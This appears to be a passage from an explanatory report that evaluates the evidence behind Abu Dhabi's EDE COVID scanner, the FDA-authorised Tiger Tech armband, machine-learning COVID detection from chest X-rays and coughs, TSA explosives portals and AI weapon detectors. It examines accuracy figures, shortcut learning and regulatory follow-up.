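Neither of them had tested a scanner; they were judging a description in a press release. But al-bab's *Mystery of Abu Dhabi's 'magnetic' Covid detectors* (December 2021) found no clear evidence of effectiveness on the website of the scanner's developer, the EDE Research Institute, and no published scientific data.

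A tool can work even if its makers are wrong about why. The model might have learned some other difference between infected and uninfected people. The accuracy tests would then be the only evidence that the scanner works, so they would need to be unusually good.

### The EDE figures

The department's review contains two sets of results. The company reported a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 98.12% after it "blindly tested" 21,342 people. A local validation on 1,093 samples, involving the public hospital operator SEHA and the Union71 laboratory, found a sensitivity of 93.5% and a specificity of 83%. The reviewers wrote that the validation "confirms similar accuracy".

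The two studies found similar sensitivities but different specificities. The scanner wrongly flags 1.88% of uninfected people by the company's figures and 17% by the local figures, which is nine times as many. Chance cannot explain the gap. Even if only 100 of the 1,093 samples came from uninfected people, there would be about two false alarms at the company's rate and 17 at the local rate. The company may have used a different alarm threshold, or chosen uninfected people who were easy to tell apart from its patients. The reviewers did not discuss the difference or report how many infected and uninfected people were in either study.

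They also credited the scanner with an accuracy similar to PCR and "much better than thermal cameras". But EDE's local false-positive rate was about one uninfected person in six, which no laboratory would accept from a PCR test. The thermal scanners in the pooled studies wrongly flagged 7.7% of people without a fever, less than half EDE's rate. If the validation was sound, EDE's advantage was that it missed only 6.5% of infected people, whereas a fever scanner misses more than half.

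The public then heard a mixture of the two studies. Gulf News quoted Farida Al Hosani, the official spokesperson for the UAE's health sector, as saying that the scanner had been tested on more than 20,000 people, with 93.5% sensitivity and 83% specificity. Those percentages match the validation on 1,093 samples. The 20,000 people could have been in a separate trial, since officials also described a pilot at Ghantoot, Yas Island and Mussaffah, but two trials are unlikely to have produced the same pair of percentages. The Quint reported the sensitivity from the announcement as 90.3%.

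Officials chose the less flattering percentages but attached them to a sample about 20 times larger than the one that apparently produced them. The announcement also did not reveal that a local check had found a false-alarm rate nine times the company's.

### The conditions of the EDE approval

The department's reviewers recommended approval on four conditions:

1. Operators use EDE only for screening and not for diagnosis.
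2. People who test positive go for a PCR test at a certified laboratory in Abu Dhabi, and false positives go on record.
3. The company sets up quality monitoring and reports adverse events and other unwanted consequences.
4. The company gives the department regular updates, on request.

The department could also stop the product at any stage, and final approval depended on meeting these conditions. The reviewers listed as disadvantages that the scanner had no international approvals, that its price was unclear, and that more data had to come from routine use.

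The condition about PCR tests covers only people the scanner flagged, so it could not reveal missed infections. None of the four conditions requires testing a sample of people with a green result.

According to a Media Office spokesperson cited in *Abu Dhabi's lightning-fast COVID-19 scanners raise privacy fears* (Gebeily, 2021), the scanners identified nobody and stored no personal data. This also meant that officials could not find missed cases by matching scans to the PCR tests many visitors had for other reasons. The privacy promise was a reasonable response to public concern. One resident said a mall guard had told him that the device also scanned his retina to check his vaccination and test status, which contradicts the spokesperson's account. Khalid Ibrahim of the Gulf Centre for Human Rights called the roll-out "not transparent". The department could have collected its data by swabbing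 consenting volunteers at the door, without identifying anybody else.

The scanner's ownership made an outside check more valuable. International Holding Company, which submitted the scanner for review, had recently bought half of the EDE Research Institute, according to al-bab. The company's chairman was Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family. The department was therefore assessing a product in which a powerful official had an interest, though this does not show that anyone influenced the review.

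### EDE in use

On 19 December 2021, Abu Dhabi began scanning people who arrived by road from the other emirates, according to the UAE government's *Moving within the UAE*. By the end of the month, vaccinated arrivals also had to show a green pass, a status on the national health app, and unvaccinated arrivals had to show a negative PCR result from the previous 96 hours. The scanner could therefore improve detection only by finding infections that the other checks had missed.

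Neither the company nor the department appears to have published any results from use, not even the number of people scanned or flagged. If the scanner had performed at the doors as it did in the local validation, a mall with 10,000 uninfected visitors a day would have turned away about 1,700 of them. Crowds that size would have been hard to miss, but the press coverage dealt with physics and privacy. So guards may well have seen far fewer red results than the validation implied.

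If operators had adjusted EDE to flag 1% of uninfected people instead of 17%, its sensitivity would have fallen from 93.5% to about 56%. This is a rough estimate from the bell-curve calculation used earlier for Naha's fever scanners. Publishing the flag rate would have let outsiders check whether the official accuracy figures could apply at the malls.

Officials withdrew the scanners in stages. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Abu Dhabi Emergency, Crisis and Disasters Committee approved removal of EDE scanners* (2022) announced that scanning at the emirate's internal border would end from 28 February 2022 and linked the change to the start of the pandemic's recovery phase. Hotels, museums and event venues stopped scanning on 10 October, under the Abu Dhabi Department of Culture and Tourism's *Removal of EDE and thermal screening at entry point* (2022). The National's *Abu Dhabi lifts requirement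 for thermal screening and EDE scanners in malls* (2022) reported the same change for malls later that month. The green pass remained in place, and a negative PCR test gave 30 days of access. None of the announcements mentioned accuracy, and thermal cameras were withdrawn at the same time as EDE, so the withdrawal is not evidence of whether the scanner worked.

### How the Tiger Tech armband was supposed to work

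The armband came from a small Miami company, Tiger Tech Solutions. A team of physicians and engineers at Mount Sinai Medical Center in Miami Beach developed it, according to Design Week's *This non-invasive armband uses machine learning to screen for Covid*. In its authorisation letter of 19 March 2021, the FDA (2021) allowed trained staff to use it on people over the age of five who had no symptoms and had just passed a temperature check.

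Its sensors use photoplethysmography, the technique behind the pulse oximeters that hospitals clip to a finger. They shine light into the skin and record how the returning light varies with each heartbeat. A processor extracts features of the pulse wave, and a machine-learning model predicts whether the wearer shows signs of certain conditions, such as blood that clots too easily, which doctors often see in COVID-19 patients. The device then shows a red or green light, or a blue light if the reading is inconclusive.

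This mechanism is much more ordinary than EDE's, but the evidence for abnormal clotting comes mostly from sick patients, while the FDA authorised the armband for people who feel well. *COVID-19-Induced Changes in Photoplethysmography* (2023) used the Tiger Tech device on 197 intensive-care patients with COVID-19 and 300 people without it. The researchers counted "dropouts", irregularities in the pulse signal that laboratory studies had linked to clotting. Every COVID-19 patient had at least one, compared with 2.3% of the others, and the dropouts rose and fell with levels of D-dimer, a substance the body produces when it breaks down clots.

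That is good evidence that the armband detects something real in very ill people, but poor evidence about how it performs on a healthy-looking pupil at a school gate. Singapore's first trial had the same limitation, because it tested patients with high fevers and so provided little evidence about mild fevers. The researchers also concluded that the armband's signal may not be specific to COVID-19. The FDA agreed, and warned that sepsis, cancer and severe allergic reactions could trigger a red light.

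Other work on similar signals has had mixed results. Lombardi, Francia and colleagues (2023), in *COVID-19 Detection Using Photoplethysmography and Neural Networks*, trained a model on finger readings from 93 patients and 90 healthy people and reached about 84% accuracy. Distinguishing patients from healthy volunteers is the easy version of the task, yet the armband's reported figures on people without symptoms were considerably better. The comparison is loose because the sensor and the model were different.

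A smartwatch study, *Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data*, offers some support for the idea that infection causes measurable changes in the body even without symptoms. The watches gave alerts for 14 of 18 infected people without symptoms. But the researchers counted any alert in the 21 days before diagnosis, and most of the alerts that users explained had other causes, including stress, alcohol and poor sleep. The watches also collected data for days, while the armband collects it for only a few minutes.

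### The hospital and school studies

The FDA relied on two studies that compared the armband with PCR tests in people without symptoms. The FDA's *Fact Sheet for Users* (2021) gives the full counts.

| | Infected, red light | Infected, green light | Uninfected, red light | Uninfected, green light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 68 | 1 | 22 | 376 |
| School | 7 | 0 | 0 | 412 |

In the hospital study, the armband detected 68 of 69 infections, a sensitivity of 98.6% (95% confidence interval 92% to nearly 100%), and correctly cleared 94.5% of uninfected people. In the school study it made no mistakes, but only seven participants were infected. Detecting all seven is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 59%, the same lower bound as for the seven patients in Singapore's first trial. A device with that sensitivity would detect all seven about once in 40 attempts (0.59⁷ ≈ 0.025).

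The school study is more informative about false alarms because it had 412 uninfected people. None were flagged, so the underlying false alarm rate is probably below 0.9%. In the hospital it was 5.5%. At that rate, the school would have had about 23 false alarms on average, and the probability of getting none is less than one in a billion. Yet FDA's press release, *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*, described the school results as "similar performance". Abu Dhabi's reviewers had likewise called a ninefold difference similar accuracy.

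Here the difference favours the product, probably because hospitals contain more people with clotting and inflammation from other causes, although the way the studies were run could also explain it. If people's health explains the difference, the armband would give few false alarms among schoolchildren and many more among older adults, and neither study could show how well it would work at a stadium or an airport, two of the places the FDA suggested for it.

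Inconclusive results, shown by a blue light, are another uncertainty because the FDA's tables have no category for them. In use, a person who gets a blue light waits five minutes and tries again. FDA's *Fact Sheet for Recipients* (2021) tells anyone who gets a second blue light to treat it as green, so an infected person with two blue lights is missed. If the studies left such people out, the reported sensitivity is higher than it would be in real use.

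Slow readings would have limited the armband's use in any case. According to Tiger Tech's *Package Insert / Instructions for Use*, the wearer must sit still for three to five minutes, and movement makes the reading take longer. A school with 1,000 pupils and 20 armbands would need two and a half to four hours to screen everyone once, not counting cleaning time.

### What a red result meant

The table works out the positive predictive value from each study's figures, for a crowd in which 1% of people are infected.

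| Study | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Share of flagged people infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDE, company's data | 96.7% | 1.88% | 51 | 34% |
| EDE, local validation | 93.5% | 17% | 5.5 | 5% |
| Armband, hospital | 98.6% | 5.5% | 18 | 15% |
| Armband, school | 100% | 0% | – | 100% |

Of 10,000 mall visitors, 100 would be infected. On the local figures, EDE would flag 93 or 94 of them and 1,683 uninfected people, so about 5% of those turned away would have the virus. On the hospital figures, the armband would flag about 99 infected people and 547 others, so about 15% of those flagged would have the virus. The school's 100% is an artefact of a small study. With the worst figures consistent with that study, a sensitivity of 59% and a false alarm rate of 0.9%, about 40% of the people the armband flagged would be infected.

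Even on the figures officials quoted, EDE's likelihood ratio was 5.5, almost the same as the 5.8 calculated earlier for a fever scanner, so a person stopped by EDE was about as likely to be infected as a person stopped by a thermal camera in the same queue. EDE would have caught about twice as many infected people, but it would also have stopped more than twice as many healthy people.

This problem is hard to see in studies where many participants are infected. In the hospital study, 15% of participants had the virus, and 68 of the 90 red lights (76%) were correct. That share would be much lower at a school gate, where fewer people are infected. The FDA's fact sheet for people screened gives a false alarm rate of about 6 in 100, which is correct but easy to misread as a 94% chance of being infected after a red light. It also tells them that they can refuse the armband, an assurance that visitors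 who refused a scan at an Abu Dhabi mall did not have.

A PCR test settles most of these flags within a day or so. Turning away 18 healthy people for every infected one may be worthwhile when a virus is filling hospitals, and the armband's ratio of five or six to one is easier to defend. But these ratios hold only if both tools perform in public as they did in their studies, which the follow-up was supposed to test.

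### Follow-up and correction

The FDA ordered Tiger Tech to collect results from real use. The company had to report on 100 consecutive red lights and 1,000 consecutive green lights at participating sites, with a same-day PCR test for every person. It had to submit at least 30 red and 100 green results six months after distribution began, up to 35 more red and 450 more green at nine months, and the rest at twelve months.

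This design is useful because it includes testing the people with green lights. Suppose again that 1% of the people screened are infected. The 1,000 green lights should include at most one infection if the armband's sensitivity is 98.6%, but about four if it is only 59%. The study would also have been affordable. At the hospital study's rates, screening about 1,550 people would produce 100 red lights, and the whole plan needed 1,100 PCR tests.

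Sensitivity cannot be calculated from such a sample alone, because the study fixes the number of red and green lights in advance. The calculation also requires the proportion of all wearers who get a red light. The FDA covered this by telling every site to record how many people it had screened and how many had a red light.

| | EDE scanner | Tiger Tech armband |
|---|---|---|
| Results published at approval | Two pairs of percentages | Full counts from both studies |
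| Follow-up PCR tests | Flagged people only | 100 flagged and 1,000 cleared people |
| Deadlines | None; updates on request | 6, 9 and 12 months after distribution began |
| Records from sites | False positives | People screened, red lights, PCR results where available |
| Power to withdraw | Department could stop it at any stage | FDA could revoke it |

The FDA's approval made later correction more likely. It would have exposed missed infections as well as false alarms, it set dates by which somebody should notice missing data, and its published counts let anyone see that the two studies disagree. Abu Dhabi's department deserves some credit for including both of EDE's specificities in its review, since the ninefold gap would otherwise be hidden. But if the department received only the data it had asked for, it could have gone through all 16 months of scanning without learning how many infected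 people the scanner had let in.

Neither the FDA nor Tiger Tech appears to have published any follow-up results. The FDA's authorisation letter required the company to send the results to the agency but not to publish them, so the study may exist in FDA files. It may also never have taken place, because the time limit began only when distribution did, and a company that sold few armbands would have struggled to collect 100 red-light results. Under the letter, the authorisation would not lapse automatically if the data failed to arrive.

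Tiger Tech announced a "first of its kind approval" in a press release (Tiger Tech, 2021) six days after a letter required the company's promotional material to state that the FDA had neither cleared nor approved the device.

FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* still listed the armband after the public health emergency ended in May 2023. The emergency authorisations rest on a separate declaration, which the US health secretary decided in June 2026 to end. According to FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19*, the remaining COVID-19 device authorisations expire with that declaration on 26 December 2026. A manufacturer can keep distributing its device after that date if the FDA has by then accepted its application for normal marketing but not yet ruled on it.

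## AI detection of COVID-19 from chest scans and coughs

While officials were approving EDE and the armband, researchers were publishing hundreds of other machine-learning models for detecting COVID-19. Most analysed chest X-rays or computed tomography (CT) scans, which combine many X-rays into a detailed image of the lungs. Others analysed recordings of coughs and speech. Many scored almost perfectly on stored data, but few went into use. Later research showed that such scores are a poor guide to how a model will perform on new patients.

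### How a model can score highly and still fail

Developers train a model on stored scans or cough recordings labelled as infected or uninfected. Training adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels, and the model can use any feature that separates the two groups, whether or not the disease causes it. Developers then test the model on examples they held back. If those come from the same collection, an irrelevant feature works as well in the test as it did in training, but it may be absent at the next hospital.

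Early in the pandemic, many teams took their X-rays of infected and uninfected patients from different places. A popular combination paired 408 images of COVID-19 patients, gathered from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 images from a single American hospital. A model could label every image correctly just by recognising which collection it came from. It could do this from the scanner's contrast settings, an arrow a journal had added, or the patient's position.

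Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found that some studies used children's X-rays as the uninfected group, so a model could score well by telling adults from children.

Another fault is data leakage, in which test examples also influence training. If two of a patient's three X-rays are in the training set and the third is in the test set, the model can classify the third correctly by recognising the patient's ribs. Roberts and colleagues found one paper that reported a test on outside data, but that data included both of the collections used for training.

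### What the reviews found

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers from January to early October 2020 that used machine learning on chest images to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. They found 2,212 and judged 319 relevant after reading them in full. They dropped 258 of these for poor documentation or quality and examined the remaining 61 in detail. They judged none of the 61 models to be of potential clinical use.

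Fifty-four of the 61 papers had a high risk of bias in at least one area, most often in how they selected patients. Only twelve tested their model on truly external data. Many also reported sensitivity and specificity without giving the threshold for flagging a case.

The 258 rejected papers may include some good models. Of those on deep learning, the kind of machine learning most teams used, 61% did not explain how the researchers chose their final model, so nobody could check whether they had picked the one that did best on the test data.

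A second group, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), kept a running review of all COVID-19 prediction models, *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*. The April 2020 update covered 66 models, including 47 for diagnosis, 34 of which used images. The reported area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the diagnostic models ranged from 0.65 to more than 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. The reviewers rated all 66 models at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none for use.

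The final version of the review by Wynants and colleagues, from 2022, includes 731 models and tests of models. They rated 545 of the 606 that predict who will fall ill or how patients will fare at high risk of bias. By then they had stopped assessing diagnostic models because ordinary COVID-19 tests had become widely available.

The two reviews are not fully independent, because Roberts and colleagues built on the other group's method and probably covered some of the same papers. A high-risk rating means that a score may be too high, but doesn't show by how much.

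### What the X-ray models had learned

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, measured the size of the error. They built models as the published papers described and trained each on one of two image collections. The first was the popular combination of journal figures and American hospital images. The second looked safer because its infected and uninfected images all came from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

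DeGrave and colleagues report that models trained on either collection scored above 0.99 on held-back images from the same collection, but 0.76 or 0.70 on images from the other. Since guessing scores 0.5, the models lost between 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models did no better. The gap also remained when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so subtle cases in the new data did not explain it.

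The researchers then mapped the parts of each image that most affected the models' answers. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the image's edges or the small letters that staff place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. These letters looked different in the infected and uninfected collections.

To confirm that the letters mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between an infected and an uninfected image. The model's estimated probability that the uninfected patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Only four of 1,000 random swaps of same-sized patches had a larger effect. In another image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the infected collection, raised the estimated odds of infection several hundredfold. These are single images, but they show that a model's output can change without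 any change in the lungs.

A test on outside data would not reveal every such cue. The models could also recognise a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray, even at new hospitals. If infected patients were more likely than uninfected patients to be men at both the original and new hospitals, a model that relied on sex would pass the outside test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

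The researchers audited their own reconstructions because most teams had published instructions for building a model but not the trained model itself, DeGrave told Physics World (*Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*). Some of the original models may therefore have been better than the reconstructions. To allow for this, the researchers built hundreds of variants and found that the choice of design mattered much less than the data.

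A comparison with doctors should also have raised doubts about scores of 0.99. In *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence* (2022), radiologists scored 0.67 at identifying COVID-19 from X-rays and an algorithm scored 0.68. Many infected people have normal-looking lungs. A model might still detect patterns that doctors cannot see, as *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19* (2021) argues, but a team claiming this needs to rule out the simpler explanation that its model has learned something about where the images came from.

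### The UK study of coughs and speech

By July 2022, researchers had published 93 papers on detecting COVID-19 from sound, and 44 of them reported scores above 0.90. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, tested audio-based screening on 67,842 people as part of the British government's pandemic response.

The volunteers joined between March 2021 and March 2022 through two programmes. Some had taken a PCR test through NHS Test and Trace, England's public testing service, mostly because they had symptoms. Others belonged to REACT, a survey that tested random samples of the population. Each volunteer filled in an online questionnaire and recorded four clips: a sentence about afternoon tea, three sharp breaths out, one forced cough and three forced coughs. PCR tests had found 23,514 of the volunteers infected.

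The study's recruitment made symptoms and infection much more closely correlated than they are in the population. Infected volunteers came mainly from people who had sought a test because they felt ill, while REACT supplied many uninfected people who felt well. Coppock and colleagues put the correlation at 0.66 under symptom-based recruitment and 0.15 in a random sample with 2% of people infected. A model could therefore score well by detecting that someone sounded ill, whatever the illness.

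The researchers had fixed their analysis plan in advance. They first split the volunteers at random into training and test groups, as earlier studies had done, and their best model scored 0.846. They then built a test group of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, pairing each infected person with an uninfected one who had the same recruitment programme, ten-year age band, gender and answers to six questions about symptoms and asthma. The score fell to 0.619 on this group.

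Training on matched volunteers as well raised the score only to 0.635. Even the remaining signal may come from something other than the virus, such as background noise or symptoms that volunteers did not report. Further analysis suggested this but was inconclusive.

Matching makes the test harder than real use, where symptoms are a legitimate clue. Coppock and colleagues therefore also simulated the general population, assuming that 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. They compared the audio model with one that used only questionnaire answers and basic facts such as age. They ran a similar comparison on another team's data.

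| Test group | Audio model | Questionnaire | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All volunteers, split at random | 0.846 | – | – |
| Matched on symptoms and other traits | 0.619 | – | – |
| Simulated general population | 0.733 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| Another team's data | 0.68 | 0.81 | – |

The questionnaire did slightly better than the recordings in the simulated population and clearly better on the outside data. The British study's questionnaire omitted fever and loss of smell, so a fuller one might have widened the gap. Adding audio to the questionnaire improved the score by 0.03, a small gain for asking everyone to make recordings.

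Whether a gain of that size is worth having depends on what a wrong answer costs. Coppock and colleagues give a formula for this. If people who are cleared behave as they would have done without a test, it simplifies to:

benefit per person = *p* × (*R* − *c*) × sensitivity − (1 − *p*) × *c* × (1 − specificity)

Here *p* is the base rate, *R* is the number of people an infected person would infect, and *c* is the harm of isolating one person, measured in infections. Suppose 2% of people are infected, *R* is 1, and everyone with symptoms isolates. In the simulated population, that rule has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 80%. If isolating 50 people is as bad as one infection (*c* = 0.02), the rule's net benefit is equivalent to preventing about nine infections per 1,000 people. If isolating five people is as bad as one infection (*c* = 0.2), the rule does net harm equivalent to about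 29 infections per 1,000 people. The same rule can therefore be worth using if people isolate for a day but harmful if they isolate for a fortnight. Across the values of *c* and *p* that Coppock and colleagues examined, adding audio to the questionnaire was better in some cases and worse in others.

### Two models that hospitals used

Most published models never left the research stage, but M Health Fairview, a group of 12 hospitals in Minnesota, put one into its patient record system on 10 November 2020. The model scored the likelihood of COVID-19 from the chest X-rays of adults who had no positive test. Its developers had tried to prevent shortcuts by training it mainly on the group's own X-rays and cropping each image to the lungs. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance*, report the checks they made before and after the launch.

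| Check | AUC |
|---|---|
| Public image collections | Above 0.95 |
| The group's own X-rays from July 2020, after the training period | 0.80 |
| Indiana University hospitals | 0.76 |
| Emory University hospitals | 0.72 |
| Live use, first week (683 X-rays) | 0.70 |
| Live use, weeks 8 to 19 (5,335 X-rays) | 0.70 |

The nearly perfect score on public data was far too high, and Sun and colleagues call it unrealistic. Checks at other hospitals predicted live performance much better.

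For weeks 8 to 19, Sun and colleagues also report a precision of 97% and a recall of 45%. These terms normally mean positive predictive value and sensitivity, but here they probably measure how well the model identified uninfected patients, because precision rose as infections became rarer. If so, 97% of the patients it cleared were uninfected, compared with 95% of all the patients scored, and it wrongly flagged 55% of uninfected patients. The published version of the study found the model less accurate than radiologists reading the same X-rays, according to Applied Radiology's *AI Diagnostic Tool Underperforms in Detecting COVID-19 on Chest Radiographs*.

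Sun and colleagues defend the tool as an addition to a doctor's judgement, noting that doctors find a white blood cell count useful for appendicitis even though it scores only 0.70–0.75. The comparison is fair if the X-ray score adds to what doctors already know from the patient's symptoms and exposure, but the study did not measure whether it does. Their checks are still a good model for other hospitals because they tested the tool at two outside hospital systems, ran a one-week pilot, and kept measuring for months.

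Singapore's national COVID-19 screening centre used its model for a narrower task. Sim, Ting and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Model*, trained the model to detect pneumonia, using radiologists' readings as the reference standard. They tested it for a week on 1,440 X-rays from the centre before connecting it to the hospital's systems. The model moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, and a radiologist still read every one.

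In live use on 3,714 X-rays, the model scored 0.95 for detecting pneumonia, with a sensitivity of 79% and specificity of 97%. It was almost useless for detecting infection, flagging 48 of 607 patients with a positive PCR test, or 8%. About 19% of flagged X-rays came from infected patients, compared with about 16% of X-rays overall. Most patients at the centre had mild symptoms or none. The missed infections did little harm because PCR tests were available to find them, but a buyer who took the 0.95 as a score for detecting COVID-19 would have been badly misled.

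The average time to report an X-ray fell from nine minutes to seven after the launch. Reordering a queue usually shortens the wait for some X-rays by lengthening it for others, so the average probably fell for another reason, such as faster reading or fewer patients. Sim and colleagues compared three weeks before the launch with three weeks after it and had no comparison group.

### The case for publishing early

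The urgency of spring 2020 justifies publishing unfinished work. PCR tests were scarce and slow, and researchers were answering a call to share findings quickly, as Wynants and colleagues note. But the checks missing from the early papers were often quick. DeGrave and colleagues needed about five hours to train each main model, and the images for an outside test were free to download. The PCR shortage also eased after the summer of 2020, which removed much of the need for diagnosis by X-ray.

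Another defence, that shared code and data let others find the mistakes, is partly right. DeGrave and colleagues used the same public images as the teams they were checking, and Coppock and colleagues released their own data and code. But only 13 of the 61 papers reviewed by Roberts and colleagues came with code, and seven of those included the trained model's settings. Public data also spread mistakes, because anyone could add images to some of the collections, so researchers could not be sure that the patients labelled as infected really were.

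A weak model's published scores can mislead people even if no hospital uses the model, because the scores stay in circulation. *Artificial Intelligence in Infectious Disease Diagnostic Technologies* (2025) still cites AUCs of up to 0.95 for COVID-19 imaging as evidence of high accuracy, and an official choosing a screening tool in the next outbreak could easily find that review first. Harm to patients is less visible. None of the research here documents a patient harmed by one of these models, and Sun and colleagues wrote a year into the pandemic that no such model that worked across hospitals was in daily use. Wynants and colleagues warned, however, that unreliable predictions could do more harm than good if doctors relied on them.

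### Reporting standards from 2025 and 2026

Reporting standards list what researchers should disclose, while bias tools help readers judge whether a study's result is trustworthy. Under STARD-AI, a 2025 standard for studies of AI diagnostic accuracy, researchers should describe where their data came from, who labelled it, how they processed it, and how the model performed on outside data, according to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026). TRIPOD+AI is a similar standard for studies that build prediction models.

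PROBAST+AI, also from 2025, updates the bias tool that both reviews used. It covers participants, predictors (the information the model uses), outcomes and analysis. With QUADAS-3, the latest version of a tool for judging diagnostic accuracy studies, reviewers rate each accuracy figure rather than the study as a whole, according to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (2026). They could therefore rate the British study's 0.846 and 0.619 differently. A companion tool, QUADAS-C, covers comparisons between tests, such as a model against a doctor.

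| Fault | Would the standards have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Infected and uninfected images from different sources | Yes, if the paper describes its sources as STARD-AI asks |
| Children as the uninfected group | Yes, under PROBAST+AI's questions about participants |
| Test images already in the training data | Only if someone traces what each collection contains |
| Volunteers recruited because of symptoms | Partly; a reviewer would see the risk but not its size |
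| Irrelevant cues present at every hospital | Probably not, because the model would pass an outside test |
| No comparison with a symptom questionnaire | Probably not; QUADAS-C rates only the comparisons a study makes |

Coppock and colleagues recommend measuring what a model adds to existing methods and testing it on people like those it will screen. DeGrave and Janizek say that each hospital in a study should supply both infected and uninfected cases, and that clinicians should help identify misleading cues before training starts.

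The older standards did not prevent the faults of 2020. Roberts and colleagues applied an existing checklist for imaging AI to 254 deep-learning papers and had to exclude 215 of them. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) notes that STARD-AI is longer than its predecessor, which may discourage researchers from using it, and that it will work only if journals and regulators adopt it. STARD-AI also does not constrain a company that publishes no study, such as the developer of EDE, unless a regulator requires one.

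## Explosives portals and AI gun detectors

The reporting standards for medical AI do not cover security equipment, which agencies and schools often buy soon after an attack. Guns and bombs are far rarer among the people screened than infections are in an epidemic, so years of normal use provide little evidence of how often a detector misses them.

### The air-puffer portals

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to run checkpoints at US airports. The 9/11 Commission recommended screening passengers for explosives. In 2004 TSA began trying out explosives trace portals, which the Congressional Research Service's *Detection of Explosives on Airline Passengers* compares to large doorframes. A passenger stepped in, puffs of air shook particles off the body and clothing, and an analyser checked them for explosives.

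The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined how the portals reached airports. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009), TSA proceeded in three steps:

1. In 2004 it tested early models from General Electric and Smiths Detection in the laboratory, then tried General Electric's at five airports and Smiths' at one.
2. Both manufacturers modified their machines after the first results, and TSA ran more laboratory tests between December 2004 and May 2005.
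3. It installed Smiths portals from July 2005 and General Electric portals from January 2006, without first testing these final models in an airport.

TSA officials knew that tests in 2004 and 2005 suggested the portals were unreliable. The agency had written 157 requirements for the portals but tested only some of them, and officials could not tell GAO which ones or why. The manufacturers had also supplied configurations for the airport trials that differed from those that had passed in the laboratory. They needed more than six months to recreate the laboratory versions, and during that time TSA decided to buy from General Electric without competition.

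TSA bought 207 portals and installed 101 of them at 36 airports. It required at least 1,460 hours of operation between critical failures. From January to May 2006, the General Electric portals averaged 559 hours, partly because of dirt and humidity in some airports. They also needed new filters more often than expected. TSA stopped installing portals in June 2006, and more than a year of work with the manufacturers failed to fix them.

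Officials said that the airport trials had collected too little data to reveal the breakdown problem, which is plausible. If breakdowns occur at random, a portal that fails every 559 hours on average has about a one in four chance of failing no more than once in 1,460 hours of testing. One machine running 16 hours a day needs three months to accumulate those hours, so a proper reliability test required several machines running for months.

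The published audit gives no detection rates because TSA treats the test results as sensitive. The public therefore knows that the portals broke down, but not how well they detected explosives when they worked. GAO found that TSA could not say whether the portals were more effective than its existing screening procedures.

TSA officials defended the decision as a quick response to the threat of suicide bombers after the 2004 bombings of Russian airliners. But the General Electric portals did not reach airports until January 2006, more than a year later, so there was time to test the final model in an airport. Installing the portals at a few airports first would also have produced the reliability data at much lower cost.

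### The testing rule that followed

GAO recommended that TSA complete operational tests, where feasible, before installing new checkpoint technology. TSA agreed and adopted a process that applies to all its technology purchases. Each product goes through laboratory tests and then operational tests in the field, under a written master plan, with a review before the field tests to confirm that it is ready. TSA also wrote a plan to ensure that airports receive the same configuration that passed, according to GAO's follow-up record on its recommendations. By April 2011 TSA had removed all 101 portals.

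GAO also wanted TSA to keep using its existing screening procedures until a new technology was proven effective. TSA had already replaced some of those procedures with full-body scanners that it had not validated in an airport. On 25 December 2009, less than three months after the audit, a man tried to bring down a flight to Detroit. GAO told Congress in 2010 that TSA had responded by raising its planned number of body scanners from 878 to 1,800 and making them a first check, where feasible, instead of a follow-up check.

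A machine that passes a test before installation can later stop working properly. In 2015 and 2016, the Department of Homeland Security tested a sample of explosives trace detectors and bottled liquid scanners already in airports, and some no longer met detection requirements, according to a later GAO audit. Routine calibration by screeners showed only that the machines were minimally operational. A software update or a new alarm setting can likewise change how an AI detector performs after it has been tested.

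### Two kinds of AI weapon detector

Schools, stadiums, hospitals and transit agencies have since bought weapon detectors that their makers describe as powered by AI. Some sense metal objects on people who walk through a gate, and others look for guns in camera images.

The best-known gate is Evolv Express, made by Evolv Technologies of Massachusetts. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects (Ferguson 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Software then classifies each object as a possible weapon or harmless. Evolv advertised that people could walk through without stopping or emptying their pockets. But the gate senses only metal, and the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called Evolv's insistence that Express is not a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction" in a complaint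 quoted by the digital rights group EFF.

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells the camera software Gun Detect. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, describes how an alert passes from the camera to the police:

1. The software examines footage from a school's existing security cameras for objects that resemble guns and estimates how likely each one is to be a threat.
2. If the estimate passes a threshold, Omnilert's own monitoring staff look at the image.
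3. If they think it could be a gun, they send it to the school district's security staff, with video and an enlarged picture.
4. The district decides whether to call the police.

The gate uses a piece of metal with the size, shape and composition of a weapon as its proxy signal, and the camera software uses a visible object that looks like a gun.

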